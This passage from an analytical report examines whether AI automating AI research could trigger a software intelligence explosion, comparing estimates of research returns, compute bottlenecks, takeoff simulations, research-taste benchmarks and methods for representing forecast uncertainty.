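The fall from 3 to 1.7 comes entirely from replacing a measured halving time of 9 months with one of 16 months. The 9-month figure, from Epoch AI, may include gains from algorithms that work only on larger hardware, which researchers would no longer get if hardware stopped growing. Davidson and Houlden therefore used Hernandez and Brown's 16-month figure, which was measured at a fixed level of performance. But the two studies also differ in their methods and in the years they cover, so scale may not explain the whole gap. With the 9-month figure,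 the final value would be 2.1.

Davidson's later example of scale-dependent algorithms suggests a smaller cut to *r*. In that example, progress falls from 3.3x to 2.5x a year when training runs stop growing, which would lower *r* by about a quarter and give a final value of 1.6.

Davidson and Houlden used a log-uniform distribution for *r* from 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2. This gives a probability of ln 3.6 / ln 9, or 58%, that *r* is above 1. Davidson and Houlden did not calculate the other rows of the next table, which scale their whole range in proportion to a different rate of efficiency growth.

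| Efficiency growth | Range of *r* | Median | Chance that *r* is above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16/9 as fast (undoing the change of halving time) | 0.7 to 6.4 | 2.1 | 84% |
| As they assumed | 0.4 to 3.6 | 1.2 | 58% |
| Half as fast | 0.2 to 1.8 | 0.6 | 27% |

A much smaller error would move the median across the threshold. If efficiency actually grew 2.5x a year rather than the measured 3x, the median would be exactly 1. But the chance of an explosion would fall only from 58% to 50%, because the range is wide. Part of that width already reflects possible errors in the measured rate. Better measurement would narrow the range as well as shift it, so the probability could move further than the table shows.

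The last adjustment partly offsets an error in the rate. Davidson and Houlden assumed that software was 10 OOMs from its limits, that *r* would fall linearly to zero over that distance, and that algorithms would advance half an OOM a year (3.2x). By 2030 that uses up 3 of the 10 OOMs, so *r* falls by 30%. If algorithms improve faster, the estimate of *r* starts higher but falls further by 2030, because more of the 10 OOMs are used up. The table applies their method to the reference rates, assuming research effort grows at the same pace in every case.

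| Annual multiplier | *r* before the last adjustment | OOMs used by 2030 | *r* in 2030 | Chance that *r* is above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 1.0 | 1.8 | 0.8 | 42% |
| 3x | 1.6 | 2.9 | 1.2 | 57% |
| 6x | 2.6 | 4.7 | 1.4 | 66% |
| 10x | 3.4 | 6.0 | 1.4 | 64% |

A fivefold difference in the annual multiplier changes the probability of an explosion by less than 25 percentage points, and the probability is slightly lower at 10x a year than at 6x. This result depends on the assumption that AI takes over research in 2030 at every rate, but faster algorithmic progress would probably bring that date forward. If AI instead took over after the same 3 orders of magnitude of progress in every case, *r* would be 2.4 at 10x a year, and the probability of an explosion would be 89%. The distance to the limits is also largely a guess.

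### Whether a shortage of chips would stop the loop

The most important objection is that researchers need chips for experiments, not just ideas. If the amount of hardware is fixed, a million AI researchers would have to share the same chips.

Ho and Whitfill estimated how much this matters from OpenAI's growth between 2022 and 2025. They assumed that research input is a weighted combination of labour and compute, with a weight of *ε* on compute:

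*r* = growth of efficiency / (*ε* × growth of compute + (1 − *ε*) × growth of labour)

They put efficiency growth at 1.1 a year in logarithms (about 3x), compute growth at 1.3 and staff growth at 0.85. They set *ε* at about two-thirds, based on the share of research money that companies spend on compute. These values give an *r* of about 0.96, which applies when labour and compute grow together. If compute is fixed and only AI labour grows, they multiply *r* by 1 − *ε*, which reduces it to about 0.3.

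Ho and Whitfill also estimated *r* from counts of published papers. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that the central estimates were between 1.2 and 1.9 for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Cutting those estimates by two-thirds leaves 0.4 to 0.6.

Davidson and Houlden made a much smaller cut for the same problem, from 4 to 3. A two-thirds cut would have made their final median about 0.5 and lowered the chance that *r* is above 1 from 58% to 21%. That is a larger effect than halving measured efficiency growth would have.

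They justified the small cut by arguing that the most useful experiments are nearly as large as the biggest training runs. The biggest runs grew along with the supply of chips, so the number of these experiments companies could do each year never rose much, yet software still improved. On this view, past progress owed little to growth in the number of experiments.

But the same premise may rule out an explosion for a different reason. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that software alone could not cause an explosion if useful experiments need to grow in proportion to frontier training runs. They consider it unclear whether experiments do need to grow this way.

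The weights matter as much as the premise. In an Alignment Forum exchange with a commenter called deep, another participant calculated an *r* of 1.8 after allowing for fixed compute. They used a weight of only 0.4 for compute and assumed that each doubling of training efficiency was equivalent to two doublings of labour. Without that assumption, *r* would be 0.9.

#### Substitutes or complements

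In Ho and Whitfill's formula, enough extra labour can always make up for missing compute. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) identifies two necessary conditions for an explosion: AI's improvement has to outpace the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, and research labour has to substitute for compute easily enough. If the second condition fails, even a high *r* would not produce an explosion.

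Economists describe how easily one input replaces another with a parameter ρ. When ρ is below zero, the inputs are complements, meaning that each is of limited use without the other. If labour and compute have equal weights and compute is fixed, the most that unlimited labour can speed up research is

2^(1/|ρ|)

With a ρ of −0.2, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would speed up software progress at most 2⁵-fold, or 32-fold. Davidson's essay *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* gives a similar limit of about 30-fold. With a ρ of −0.5, the limit is fourfold. Research would still be far faster than today for a while, but it could not keep accelerating, and progress would slow as ideas got harder to find.

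In 2025 Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued that a software intelligence explosion would be short. According to Davidson and Houlden, who expected it to last for several orders of magnitude of algorithmic progress, Erdil and Barnett doubted that it could last for more than one. Erdil had co-written the 2024 estimates that put *r* above 1 in four of the five fields, so the disagreement was mainly about compute. According to an Epoch AI post quoted in Davidson's essay, the length of the explosion depends on how strongly experiments and ideas complement each other, and nobody has a good estimate.

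*Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D*, a reply to Erdil and Barnett, objects that they left out a second feedback loop, in which AI improves the design of chips. Together, the two loops could accelerate progress even if software could not do it alone. This is a reasonable defence of an intelligence explosion in general, but it leaves open whether progress would need better hardware.

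Eth and Davidson argue that researchers could get around a shortage of compute. As algorithms improve, an experiment of a given size needs less compute. Researchers can also run small experiments and extrapolate, as OpenAI did when it predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. AI researchers could catch bugs before an experiment runs and stop it as soon as the answer is clear. They could also focus on improvements that need little compute, such as better prompts and tools.

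Running experiments with less compute helps only while small experiments remain informative. Ho cites Alex Paino, who helped pre-train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". If researchers have to test every idea at frontier scale, they use the saved compute for larger experiments instead of more of them.

The historical evidence on whether compute and research labor are complements is ambiguous. Compute per researcher has changed by several orders of magnitude without either input becoming an obvious hard limit, which counts against strong complementarity. But the number of frontier-scale experiments per researcher has not grown in the same way, so history is weaker evidence on whether those experiments and research labor are complements. Epoch AI also notes that software and hardware have improved at similarly rapid rates,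 as we would expect if software progress depended on better hardware.

### Estimates from 2026

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, by Karthik Tadepalli of the research organisation GovAI, separates two things that earlier estimates combined. Efficiency is how much research AI does per unit of compute on tasks it can already perform. Capability is the share of research tasks it can perform at all. The usual models assume that enough weak researchers can match a brilliant one, which Tadepalli finds implausible for AI research.

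In his model an explosion needs both to improve quickly. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people eventually hold everything up. If only capability improves, a fixed stock of chips has to cover more and more tasks. Each has its own version of *r*:

efficiency returns = *λη* / *β*

capability returns = *λμ* / ((1 − *σ*) × *β*)

Here *η* is how much each advance in AI technology raises efficiency, and *μ* is how much it shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. *λ* is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work, *β* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and *σ* measures how easily extra work on one task makes up for too little on another. Both returns must be above 1.

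Tadepalli estimated capability returns at 3.45 (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and efficiency returns at 1.07 (0.45 to 2.52). Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of his simulations, and an explosion occurred in 49%. When he divided the simulations into fifths by the speed of efficiency growth, an explosion occurred in none of the slowest fifth and 85% of the fastest. Learning the true rate of efficiency growth would resolve 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while learning all the other inputs together would resolve 24%.

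These results don't address the main objection, because the model counts only the chips that run AI researchers as compute. Tadepalli says the model does not cover shortages of compute for experiments or training. The 49% is therefore best read as the chance of an explosion if such shortages don't matter.

Chan and colleagues concluded that diminishing returns would probably not prevent an explosion, but that the evidence on compute was mixed. Their paper does not independently support a high *r*, because Eth and Davidson co-wrote it and its figures come from Ho and Whitfill.

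Separately, Ho suggested that measured efficiency growth might include gains that come only from using more compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes most of the gains it measured to two innovations, which became more valuable as training runs grew. Crediting those gains to research effort overestimates *r* for a world with fixed hardware. This made Ho think an explosion less likely, though still possible. Gains from better training data, which may account for much of the recent progress, might not depend on scale in the same way.

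The table extends several estimates to the reference rates, holding the growth of research effort fixed. The last column gives the annual multiplier at which *r* would equal 1. None of the named works includes this comparison.

| Estimate | 2x | 3x | 6x | 10x | Rate needed for *r* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum exchange with deep, compute weight 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 3.3 | 2.0x |
| Tadepalli, efficiency returns | 0.8 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 2.4x |
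| Ho and Whitfill's OpenAI data, compute weight one-third | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 4.5x |
| Ho and Whitfill's language model papers, compute weight two-thirds | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 5.7x |
| Ho and Whitfill's OpenAI data, compute weight two-thirds | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 32x |

In the first two rows, the rate needed for an explosion is between 2x and 3x a year, so the gap between the experimental estimates and the usual figure of 3x is large enough to change the outcome. In the next two, an explosion needs a rate of about 5x or 6x, which is plausible but not well established. In the last row, even 10x is too slow. If labour and compute are strong complements, no rate of efficiency growth is fast enough.

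An error in measured efficiency growth could therefore overturn the case for an explosion, but only if AI labour can largely replace compute. Tadepalli's 49% assumes that experiments will not run short of chips, and the evidence for that assumption is weak. But Tadepalli also used a median rate of 2.5x a year, and the true rate may well be higher. The chance that software progress would accelerate by itself on fixed hardware seems to be roughly 35%, near the bottom of Eth and Davidson's range.

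## How much do the speed and size of takeoff depend on the rate?

Whether *r* is above 1 determines only whether software progress speeds up or slows down after AI takes over research. The speed of takeoff also depends on how fast software is improving at that moment, and its size depends on how much room for improvement remains. Davidson and Houlden's simulation for Forethought combines these factors.

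### Software progress after full automation

The simulation begins when AI can do all of an AI company's research. Davidson and Houlden define this as replacing each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast, which multiplies research labour by 900. The simulation holds the company's chips fixed from then on. Each run draws four inputs at random.

| Input | Range | Median |
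|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 to 32 times | 8 times |
| Returns to software research, *r* | 0.4 to 3.6 | 1.2 |
| Distance to the limits of software | 6 to 16 OOMs | 11 OOMs |
| Penalty for parallel work, *p* | 0.15 to 0.6 | 0.3 |

The last input, *p*, measures how much extra labour helps when a company adds it all at once. Doubling the labour multiplies the pace of research by 2ᵖ, which is only 1.23 at the median value of *p*. The lower *p* is, the less the added labour speeds up research.

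Davidson and Houlden estimate the initial speed-up from surveys and rough models. Five AI researchers, asked how much AI of this kind would speed up overall progress, gave answers from 2x to 20x, with a geometric mean of 5x. Davidson and Houlden convert that mean to 10x for software alone. When the same researchers estimated each source of the gain separately, their answers implied 28x. A simple economic model gives 15x, the product of 2.8 from having 30 times as many researchers and 5.5 from thinking 30 times as fast. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median of 8x because weaker AI systems might already have found the easy improvements.

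They estimate how far training efficiency is from its limits by comparing AI with human learning. They assume that a brain performs about 10²⁴ FLOP in 30 years, and that a company would use about 10²⁸ to train the first fully automated researcher. Training could then become about 4 OOMs more efficient (range 2 to 6) before it matched human learning. They allow a further 4 to 10 OOMs from better data and learning methods, and acknowledge a fair amount of guesswork.

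The inputs determine how long each doubling of software takes:

time for the next doubling = 2^(*p*(1/*r* − 1)) × time for the last one

This rule adds *p* to the one from the example of AI researchers writing papers. Because *p* is well below 1, each doubling differs less from the previous one. A doubling of software here means any improvement as useful as running twice as many copies of the AI.

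Davidson and Houlden assume that software has recently doubled every three months in this sense. An eightfold speed-up cuts the first doubling time to 11.4 days. With *r* at 1.2 and *p* at 0.3, each doubling takes 0.966 times as long as the last, so the next three take 11.0, 10.6 and 10.3 days. The table shows how the sequence continues if *r* stays constant.

| *r* | First doubling | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten |
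|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 11.4 days | 20 days | 40 days | 230 days |
| 1.2 | 11.4 days | 9.9 days | 8.4 days | 98 days |
| 2.5 | 11.4 days | 6.9 days | 3.7 days | 69 days |

In the simulation, *r* falls steadily towards zero as software approaches its limits. A run that starts at 1.2 drops to 1 after a sixth of the distance to those limits, or about 1.8 OOMs at the median, and progress slows from there. If each doubling kept taking 11.4 days, a year would contain 32 doublings, or eight years of software progress at the old pace. Davidson and Houlden assume that software supplied half of all recent AI progress, so this equals four years of overall progress.

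They report their results in these units.

| Version | 3+ years of progress in a year | 3+ years in four months | 10+ years in a year | 10+ years in four months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main simulation | 57% | 41% | 18% | 12% |
| Allowing for retraining | 57% | 41% | 19% | 14% |
| Gradual automation | 59% | 48% | 32% | 24% |

The retraining version accounts for the time needed to train each new generation of AI. If progress doubles in speed, training runs have to become half as long, so the company uses some of its software gains to shorten them. This slows the acceleration, but it also makes the later slowdown milder, and the results barely change.

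In the version with gradual automation, the speed-up starts at 10% and grows over five years. Because software is less advanced at the start of this version, Davidson and Houlden use a higher *r*, with a median of 1.7, and put the limits 3 OOMs further away. They suspect that these more aggressive inputs explain the higher chance of ten years of progress in one year.

### Where the measured rate enters

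The starting doubling time depends directly on the measured rate. Davidson and Houlden began with Epoch AI's estimate that training efficiency doubles every 8 or 9 months. That estimate leaves out post-training, so they shortened the doubling time to 6 months, which is 4x a year. They then halved it to 3 months, using the same factor of 2 that converts training efficiency into research labour in their estimate of *r*.

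An error in the rate lengthens or shortens the whole simulation. If the true rate is 2x a year instead of 4x, every doubling takes twice as long, as it would if the initial speed-up were 4 instead of 8. The measured rate also affects *r*, as the previous section showed. If *r* is 0.8 at 2x a year and 1.4 at 10x, the two effects together mean that the first ten doublings take about 290 days at 2x and 53 days at 10x. The initial speed-up is more uncertain than the rate, since the fastest value Davidson and Houlden consider is 16 times the slowest.

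The measured rate of algorithmic progress also determines software's share of past progress. Assuming physical compute grew 3.6x a year, algorithms supplied 35% of the growth in effective compute if they improved 2x a year and 64% if they improved 10x a year. The assumption that they supplied half is right only if they also improved about 3.6x a year.

They convert the distance to the limits into years using a third figure, past growth in effective compute of about 10x a year. At that rate, 6 to 16 OOMs is 6 to 16 years of progress. This does not quite fit their other assumptions, that software grew 4x a year and supplied half of the growth. Those imply total growth of 16x a year, which makes the same distance only 5 to 13 years of progress.

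### Why "years of progress" partly hide an error

Measuring takeoff in years of progress means comparing the rate of software improvement after automation with the rate before it. If measurements show that algorithmic progress has been faster than forecasters thought, both rates are higher, so their ratio changes less than either rate does.

The next table assumes that progress speeds up eightfold and then stays at that pace, and that compute grew 3.6x a year in the past. The last column gives the share of Davidson and Houlden's range of 6 to 16 OOMs that leaves room for at least ten years of progress.

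| Annual multiplier before automation | Software gain in the first year | The same gain in years of progress | Range with room for ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 2.4 OOMs | 2.8 | 74% |
| 3x | 3.8 OOMs | 3.7 | 57% |
| 6x | 6.2 OOMs | 4.7 | 27% |
| 10x | 8.0 OOMs | 5.1 | 4% |

The gain in orders of magnitude (OOMs) differs 3.3-fold between the slowest and fastest reference rates, while the gain in years differs only 1.8-fold. The gain in years still differs because software accounts for a larger share of past progress at the higher rate.

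Some of this cancellation is legitimate. People saw how much AI improved from 2022 to 2025, whatever the growth in effective compute behind it. If effective compute grew faster than they thought, each OOM produced a smaller gain in ability. Gains in ability are therefore better described in years of progress than in OOMs, for the same reason that the algorithmic rate cancels out of forecasts based on capability trends.

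The limits of software do not cancel in this way, because Davidson and Houlden estimate them in OOMs. Ten years of progress is 8.6 OOMs at 2x a year and 15.6 OOMs at 10x, which is almost the top of their range. At 10x, their 18% chance of ten years of progress in one year would therefore fall almost to zero, even though software would be improving faster than in their simulation. Their claim that a takeoff of that size is possible but unlikely depends on the rate more than readers would expect from the headline figures.

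If the rate is faster, takeoff might also start closer to the limits of algorithmic efficiency. Davidson and Houlden assume that training the first fully automated researcher takes 10²⁸ FLOP. If better algorithms let a company train one with 10²⁶, which is more than most of Anthropic's 2026 models used, the gap to human efficiency would shrink from 4 orders of magnitude to 2.

Uncertainty about the rate has less effect on the survey answers behind the initial speed-up. The researchers surveyed said that overall progress would be about five times as fast. To produce that, software progress would have to speed up 14-fold if software accounted for 35% of past progress, and about 8-fold if it accounted for 64%. In either case, the company would make about five years of progress in a year. Someone who accepts these answers hardly needs the measured rate until software nears its limits.

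The claim that progress would run at least three times as fast depends moderately on the rate. With Davidson and Houlden's speed-up of 8, the claim holds at rates of 3x, 6x and 10x a year but narrowly fails at 2x.

### The AI Futures Model after the automated coder

The AI Futures Model takes a different approach to takeoff because AI Futures Project expects progress to depend mainly on research taste once AI has automated coding. Research taste is skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from their results. Faster coding helps less and less because the company runs short of chips for experiments. Better taste partly makes up for that shortage by making each experiment more valuable. Kwa's simpler model for METR treats taste and engineering as one skill, and he uses it only to forecast timelines.

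After the automated coder, the model's next milestone is an AI whose research taste matches that of the company's best human researcher. The last is superintelligence, an AI whose lead over the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks is twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional.

Takeoff is fastest when better taste alone makes each doubling of AI's contribution to research come sooner than the last. AI Futures Project calls this a taste-only singularity. It requires taste to improve faster than ideas get harder to find. In the median case, each doubling of effective compute multiplies the value of the AI's research choices by 2^0.248 (about 1.19) and the effort needed for further progress by 2^0.315 (about 1.24). Each doubling of AI's contribution then takes 2^(0.315/0.248 − 1), or about 1.2, times as long as the last.

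The median run does not accelerate on taste alone, but 38% of runs do. In 17% of them, each doubling takes less than 0.7 times as long as the one before, which is at least as aggressive as the earlier AI 2027 model.

Unlike Davidson and Houlden, the forecasters let the company's stock of chips keep growing, so a run of their model can still reach superintelligence without a taste-only singularity. With Lifland's parameters, the model gives a 26% chance of getting from the automated coder to superintelligence in under a year and 43% in under three years. His own estimates are higher, at 30% and 60%, mainly because the model leaves out AI's effects on chip design, chip production and the wider economy.

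The length of takeoff depends most on how fast AI's taste improves with effective compute. Several other inputs, including the growth rate of software efficiency in 2024, can stretch the time from automated coder to superintelligence beyond six and a half years. If efficiency grew slowly that year, the simulated company is progressing more slowly when takeoff starts.

The measured rate also bears on the comparison between taste and the difficulty of ideas. Suppose a forecaster estimates both numbers from the historical record. The 0.248 is the yearly growth of taste divided by the yearly growth of effective compute, *c* + *a*. The 0.315 is the yearly growth of research effort divided by the growth of algorithmic efficiency, *a*. Dividing one by the other gives

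taste gain / added difficulty = (growth of taste / growth of research effort) × *a* / (*c* + *a*)

The last factor is software's share of growth in effective compute, which also matters in Davidson and Houlden's simulation. If the median case is correct for a rate of 3x a year, then each doubling takes 59% longer than the last at a rate of 2x, about as long at 6x, and 6% less time at 10x. The rate can move the median run across the threshold where doublings start to get shorter, but going from 2x to 10x changes the ratio between successive doubling times by less than a factor of two.

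The *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) changed the forecasters' takeoff model to simulate the training run that a company needs before it can use its software improvements. This makes very fast takeoffs less likely. Davidson and Houlden had found that retraining hardly mattered, perhaps because their initial speed-up already allowed for some training time.

### Evidence on research taste

When the AI Futures Project published its model in December 2025, nobody had directly measured how fast AI's research taste was improving, so the forecasters estimated it from how quickly AI had moved through the human range on other skills. *TastyBench*, an early attempt at measurement by Mahajan and colleagues, split taste into a strategic part, choosing which problem to work on, and a tactical part, choosing how to tackle it. They found that models were poor at predicting which papers would quickly gather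 citations.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) is a better test of the tactical part. It has eight open-ended AI research tasks, such as selecting training data for a language model. The model being tested only designed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same separate AI agent wrote and ran the code in every run. Each attempt had 40 hours on a single H100, a chip widely used for AI.

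Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts to do the same tasks with the same coding agent, and used the best attempt at each task as the baseline. They then calculated how much less computation a model needed to reach the same score. A model that matches the baseline with 20 hours of computation instead of 40 has a compute multiplier of 2.

The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37. Among frontier models, the multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every 3.0 months (1.7 to 5.0) since. It now doubles with each 4.6-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which takes less than four months at the index's present pace.

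Jaffe and Sherburn put this figure into the AI Futures Model with Kokotajlo's parameters, which had implied a doubling about every 8 points. The share of runs with a taste-only singularity rose from 51% to 88%. The median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028, and the chance of reaching it before 2030 rose from 46% to 69%. They call these results naive extrapolations.

The AI Futures forecasters had already seen early results from the benchmark. According to the *Q2.5 2026 timelines update*, Lifland raised his median from 2.1 to 2.3 for the speed at which taste improves, a much smaller change than Jaffe and Sherburn's substitution. Kokotajlo left his at 3 because it was already higher.

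Lifland's caution seems justified. The 95% interval for the new doubling time is 3.1 to 8.8 points, which includes Kokotajlo's original assumption. The result also depends on how researchers score progress. When Jaffe and Sherburn compared the models' final scores instead of the computation they needed, they found no acceleration, and the scores doubled only every 14.6 months. The compute multiplier is closer to what the AI Futures Model needs, because taste in that model acts like extra computation for experiments. But a model can reach a known standard much sooner without going much beyond it.

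The tasks also gave quick, reliable feedback, which frontier research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method in four tasks, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell by a similar proportion. With only four tasks, neither drop was statistically significant. Because the drops were similar, they are not evidence that taste improves more slowly in messier conditions, even if taste is worse there.

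Jaffe and Sherburn also sorted 540 of the models' final submissions by originality. Most were tuned versions of existing recipes or combinations of published methods, and none contained a newly invented component. The experts did not invent any either, and only 8% of their submissions substantially changed a borrowed component. The models' lack of inventions with only 40 hours of computation on one chip may therefore be weak evidence of what they could do with a company's resources.

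The benchmark doesn't test skill at choosing problems, which Jaffe and Sherburn assume improves as fast as the rest. The little evidence on broader judgement is less favourable to AI. In TASTE, a benchmark of 92 pairs of AI safety proposals from Anthropic, the best model agreed with experienced researchers about which proposal was better 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers and 50% for guessing. TASTE measures agreement with other people's preferences, so a model with good but unusual judgement would also score badly.

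If problem selection improves so slowly that the overall doubling time doubles from 4.6 to 9.2 index points, taste would be improving more slowly than Kokotajlo assumed before the new evidence. The chance of a taste-only singularity with his parameters would then be below 51%.

The share of research that AI directs also matters. Jaffe and Sherburn applied their result to the model in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which gives the conditions under which AI could speed up algorithmic progress without outside help. Reported gains from AI assistance had been too small to meet those conditions. Adding better taste was enough for most of the plausible range of inputs, provided that AI directed every experiment and no research money went to people. If a third of the money still went to human researchers, progress sustained itself only in the upper half of the range, and not at all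 once experiments took more than about 30% of the budget.

With Kokotajlo's other parameters, the chance of a taste-only singularity seems closer to 65% than to 88%. The new measurements are evidence of faster improvement in designing experiments, but they cover only small problems with clear scoring and about ten months of rapid growth.

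## How should a forecast represent this uncertainty?

Forecasters may consider it possible that algorithms improve 2x, 3x, 6x or 10x a year. The best available way to turn that range into a date is to run many simulations that sample the growth rates of compute and algorithms jointly, to include more than one model, and to publish any manual adjustment next to the unadjusted result. Simpler methods leave out information that can move the late end of a forecast by years.

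To see how much each choice matters, suppose 6 OOMs of effective compute remain at the start of 2027, and the forecaster's central estimates are that physical compute grows 3.6x a year and algorithms improve 3x a year. The uncertainty about each rate follows a bell curve, with a standard deviation of 0.15 OOMs a year for compute and 0.2 for algorithms. That gives a 90% chance that compute grows between 2x and 6.3x a year, and the same chance that algorithms improve between 1.4x and 6.4x. The 10th and 90th percentiles are the dates by which AI has arrived in a tenth and nine-tenths of the simulations.

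| Method | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single value | | October 2032 | |
| Fast, central and slow scenarios | January 2031 | October 2032 | April 2037 |
| Monte Carlo, independent rates | June 2031 | October 2032 | May 2035 |
| Monte Carlo, correlation of 0.3 | April 2031 | October 2032 | December 2035 |
| Monte Carlo, correlation of 0.6 | March 2031 | October 2032 | July 2036 |
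| Mix of two models | April 2031 | June 2033 | December 2039 |
| Correlation of 0.6, adjusted by hand | | late 2034 | mid-2042 |

The scenario row gives the dates of three scenarios instead of percentiles.

### Single values and scenarios

A single value gives one date and doesn't show how wrong it could be, which was Hobbhahn's objection to Cotra's fixed halving times. It can also combine several judgements in one number. Genewein and colleagues call their figure of 10x annual growth in effective compute conservative, and at that rate 6 OOMs take six years. But they also cite growth of 4x a year in the compute of the largest training runs and an estimate of 6x for algorithms, which together make 24x a year. At that rate, 6 OOMs take 4.3 years.

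Adjustable controls let readers change a forecast's assumptions. The AI Futures Project's website has sliders for the five most influential inputs to its model. In the worked example, a slider for algorithmic progress would move the date from January 2034 at 2x a year to November 2030 at 10x. Sliders show the result of each setting, but readers have to decide for themselves how plausible the setting is.

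Scenarios have a similar weakness. The slow scenario in the table sets both rates at their 10th percentiles, and the fast one sets both at their 90th. If the two rates are independent, the slow scenario has only a 3.6% chance of being too early, not the roughly 10% a reader might assume, because both rates are rarely that low together.

The best-known scenario in the field, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), also shows how readers can mistake a scenario for a central forecast. Seven months after publication, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note that 2027 had been their most likely year, while their medians were somewhat later. The most likely year and the median differ whenever a distribution has a long late tail. In the worked example with independent rates, the most likely date is about half a year before the median.

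Sarma and colleagues still recommend that policymakers use forecasts to build scenarios. They compare this with defence planning, where officials prepare for a dangerous contingency without first agreeing on its probability. That is a good reason to write scenarios for planners, but such scenarios don't help someone who needs to know how likely a given date is.

### Independent and correlated rates

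The total growth rate is *c* + *a*, so its variance is

σ² = σ_a² + σ_c² + 2 × ρ × σ_a × σ_c

where ρ is the correlation between the two rates. With independent rates, σ is 0.25 OOMs a year. With a correlation of 0.6 it is 0.31, because a future with slow compute growth then tends to have slow algorithmic progress as well.

The median date doesn't change. The 10th percentile comes three months earlier and the 90th comes 14 months later, and the chance of waiting more than ten years rises from 4% to 8%. Most of the effect is on later dates, as in the earlier 12-OOM example.

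*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* argues that researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which need chips. This would make the correlation positive. In this example, it would be about 0.6 if all algorithmic progress scaled with compute growth, and about 0.3 if half of it did.

Errors in measuring past growth can produce a negative correlation, because overestimating compute growth leads to underestimating algorithmic progress. With a correlation of −0.6, the 10th and 90th percentiles are October 2031 and April 2034, and independent draws would make the forecast look less certain than it is. A simulation can handle both effects by drawing the combined past growth of compute and algorithms as one number, then drawing future changes in compute growth separately and letting algorithmic progress partly follow them.

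A positive correlation between two quantities widens the uncertainty in their sum but narrows the uncertainty in their ratio, so it matters for estimates of ratios such as *r*. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* samples the growth of efficiency and of research effort independently because the estimates come from unrelated data. The two growth rates could still be correlated, since companies that hire faster probably also find improvements faster. With a correlation of 0.5, the paper's 95% interval for efficiency returns would narrow from 0.45–2.52 to roughly 0.54–2.1.

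Forecasters can disagree about the sign of a correlation. AI Futures Project's model links the inputs that govern how fast AI improves at coding and at research taste, so early arrival tends to come with a fast takeoff. Kokotajlo doubted this in the project's December 2025 post, suggesting that a late arrival might lead to an extremely fast takeoff because companies would have accumulated so many chips by then.

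### How the shape of a distribution sets the tails

Forecasters often know only a plausible range for an input and have to choose how to spread probability across it. A triangular distribution rises from the lowest value to a best guess and then falls to the highest, both in straight lines. A log-uniform distribution gives every doubling of the input the same probability, so a rate between 0.1 and 0.2 OOMs a year is as likely as one between 0.5 and 1.

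The next table shows four ways to represent uncertainty about the rate of algorithmic progress within the same range, 0.1 to 1 OOM a year (1.3x to 10x). All four assume that compute grows 3.6x a year.

| Distribution of the algorithmic rate | Median annual multiplier | 10th percentile wait | Median wait | 90th percentile wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triangular in OOMs a year, peak at 3x | 3.3x | 4.5 years | 5.6 years | 7.1 years |
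| Log-uniform in OOMs a year | 2.1x | 4.4 years | 6.9 years | 8.8 years |
| Flat over halving times | 1.5x | 5.5 years | 8.1 years | 9.0 years |
| Flat over annual multipliers | 5.6x | 4.0 years | 4.6 years | 6.8 years |

The early dates from the triangular and log-uniform versions match, but their late dates differ by 1.7 years. The last two rows show that a flat distribution isn't neutral. Weighting all halving times from 3.6 to 36 months equally favors slow progress because most of that range consists of slow rates, while weighting all annual multipliers equally favors fast progress because most of their range consists of fast rates.

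The choice of distribution also affects the probability of a software intelligence explosion. Davidson and Houlden's log-uniform distribution for *r* gives a 58% chance that *r* is above 1, whereas a flat one over the same range would give 81%.

All four shapes give no probability to rates outside the range. A log-normal distribution has no upper limit, so it gives some probability to very fast progress, but the forecaster has to decide how quickly that probability falls as the rate increases.

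The choice of summary statistic also matters when a distribution has a long tail. In *Monte Carlo analysis*, the results page for Davidson's takeoff simulation, the median time from 20% to 100% automation of the economy is 2.9 years and the mean is 5.1 years. One run in a hundred takes 28 years or more.

### Which inputs matter most

Changing one input at a time can mislead, as Davidson's reviewer warned. In the worked example, where compute grows 3.6x a year, raising algorithmic progress from 3x to 6x a year brings arrival forward by 1.3 years. If compute grew only 1.25x a year, the same change would bring arrival forward by 3.6 years. Varying algorithmic progress alone would not show that its effect depends on compute growth.

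Variance-based sensitivity analysis changes all the inputs at once and asks how much of the spread in the result would disappear if the forecaster learned one of them exactly. For an input *x* and a result *Y*, the share is

*S* = 1 − E(Var[*Y* | *x*]) / Var(*Y*)

The numerator is the average variance that remains after learning *x*. In the worked example with independent rates, the algorithmic rate accounts for 0.2² / (0.2² + 0.15²), or 64%, of the variance in total growth, and compute for the other 36%.

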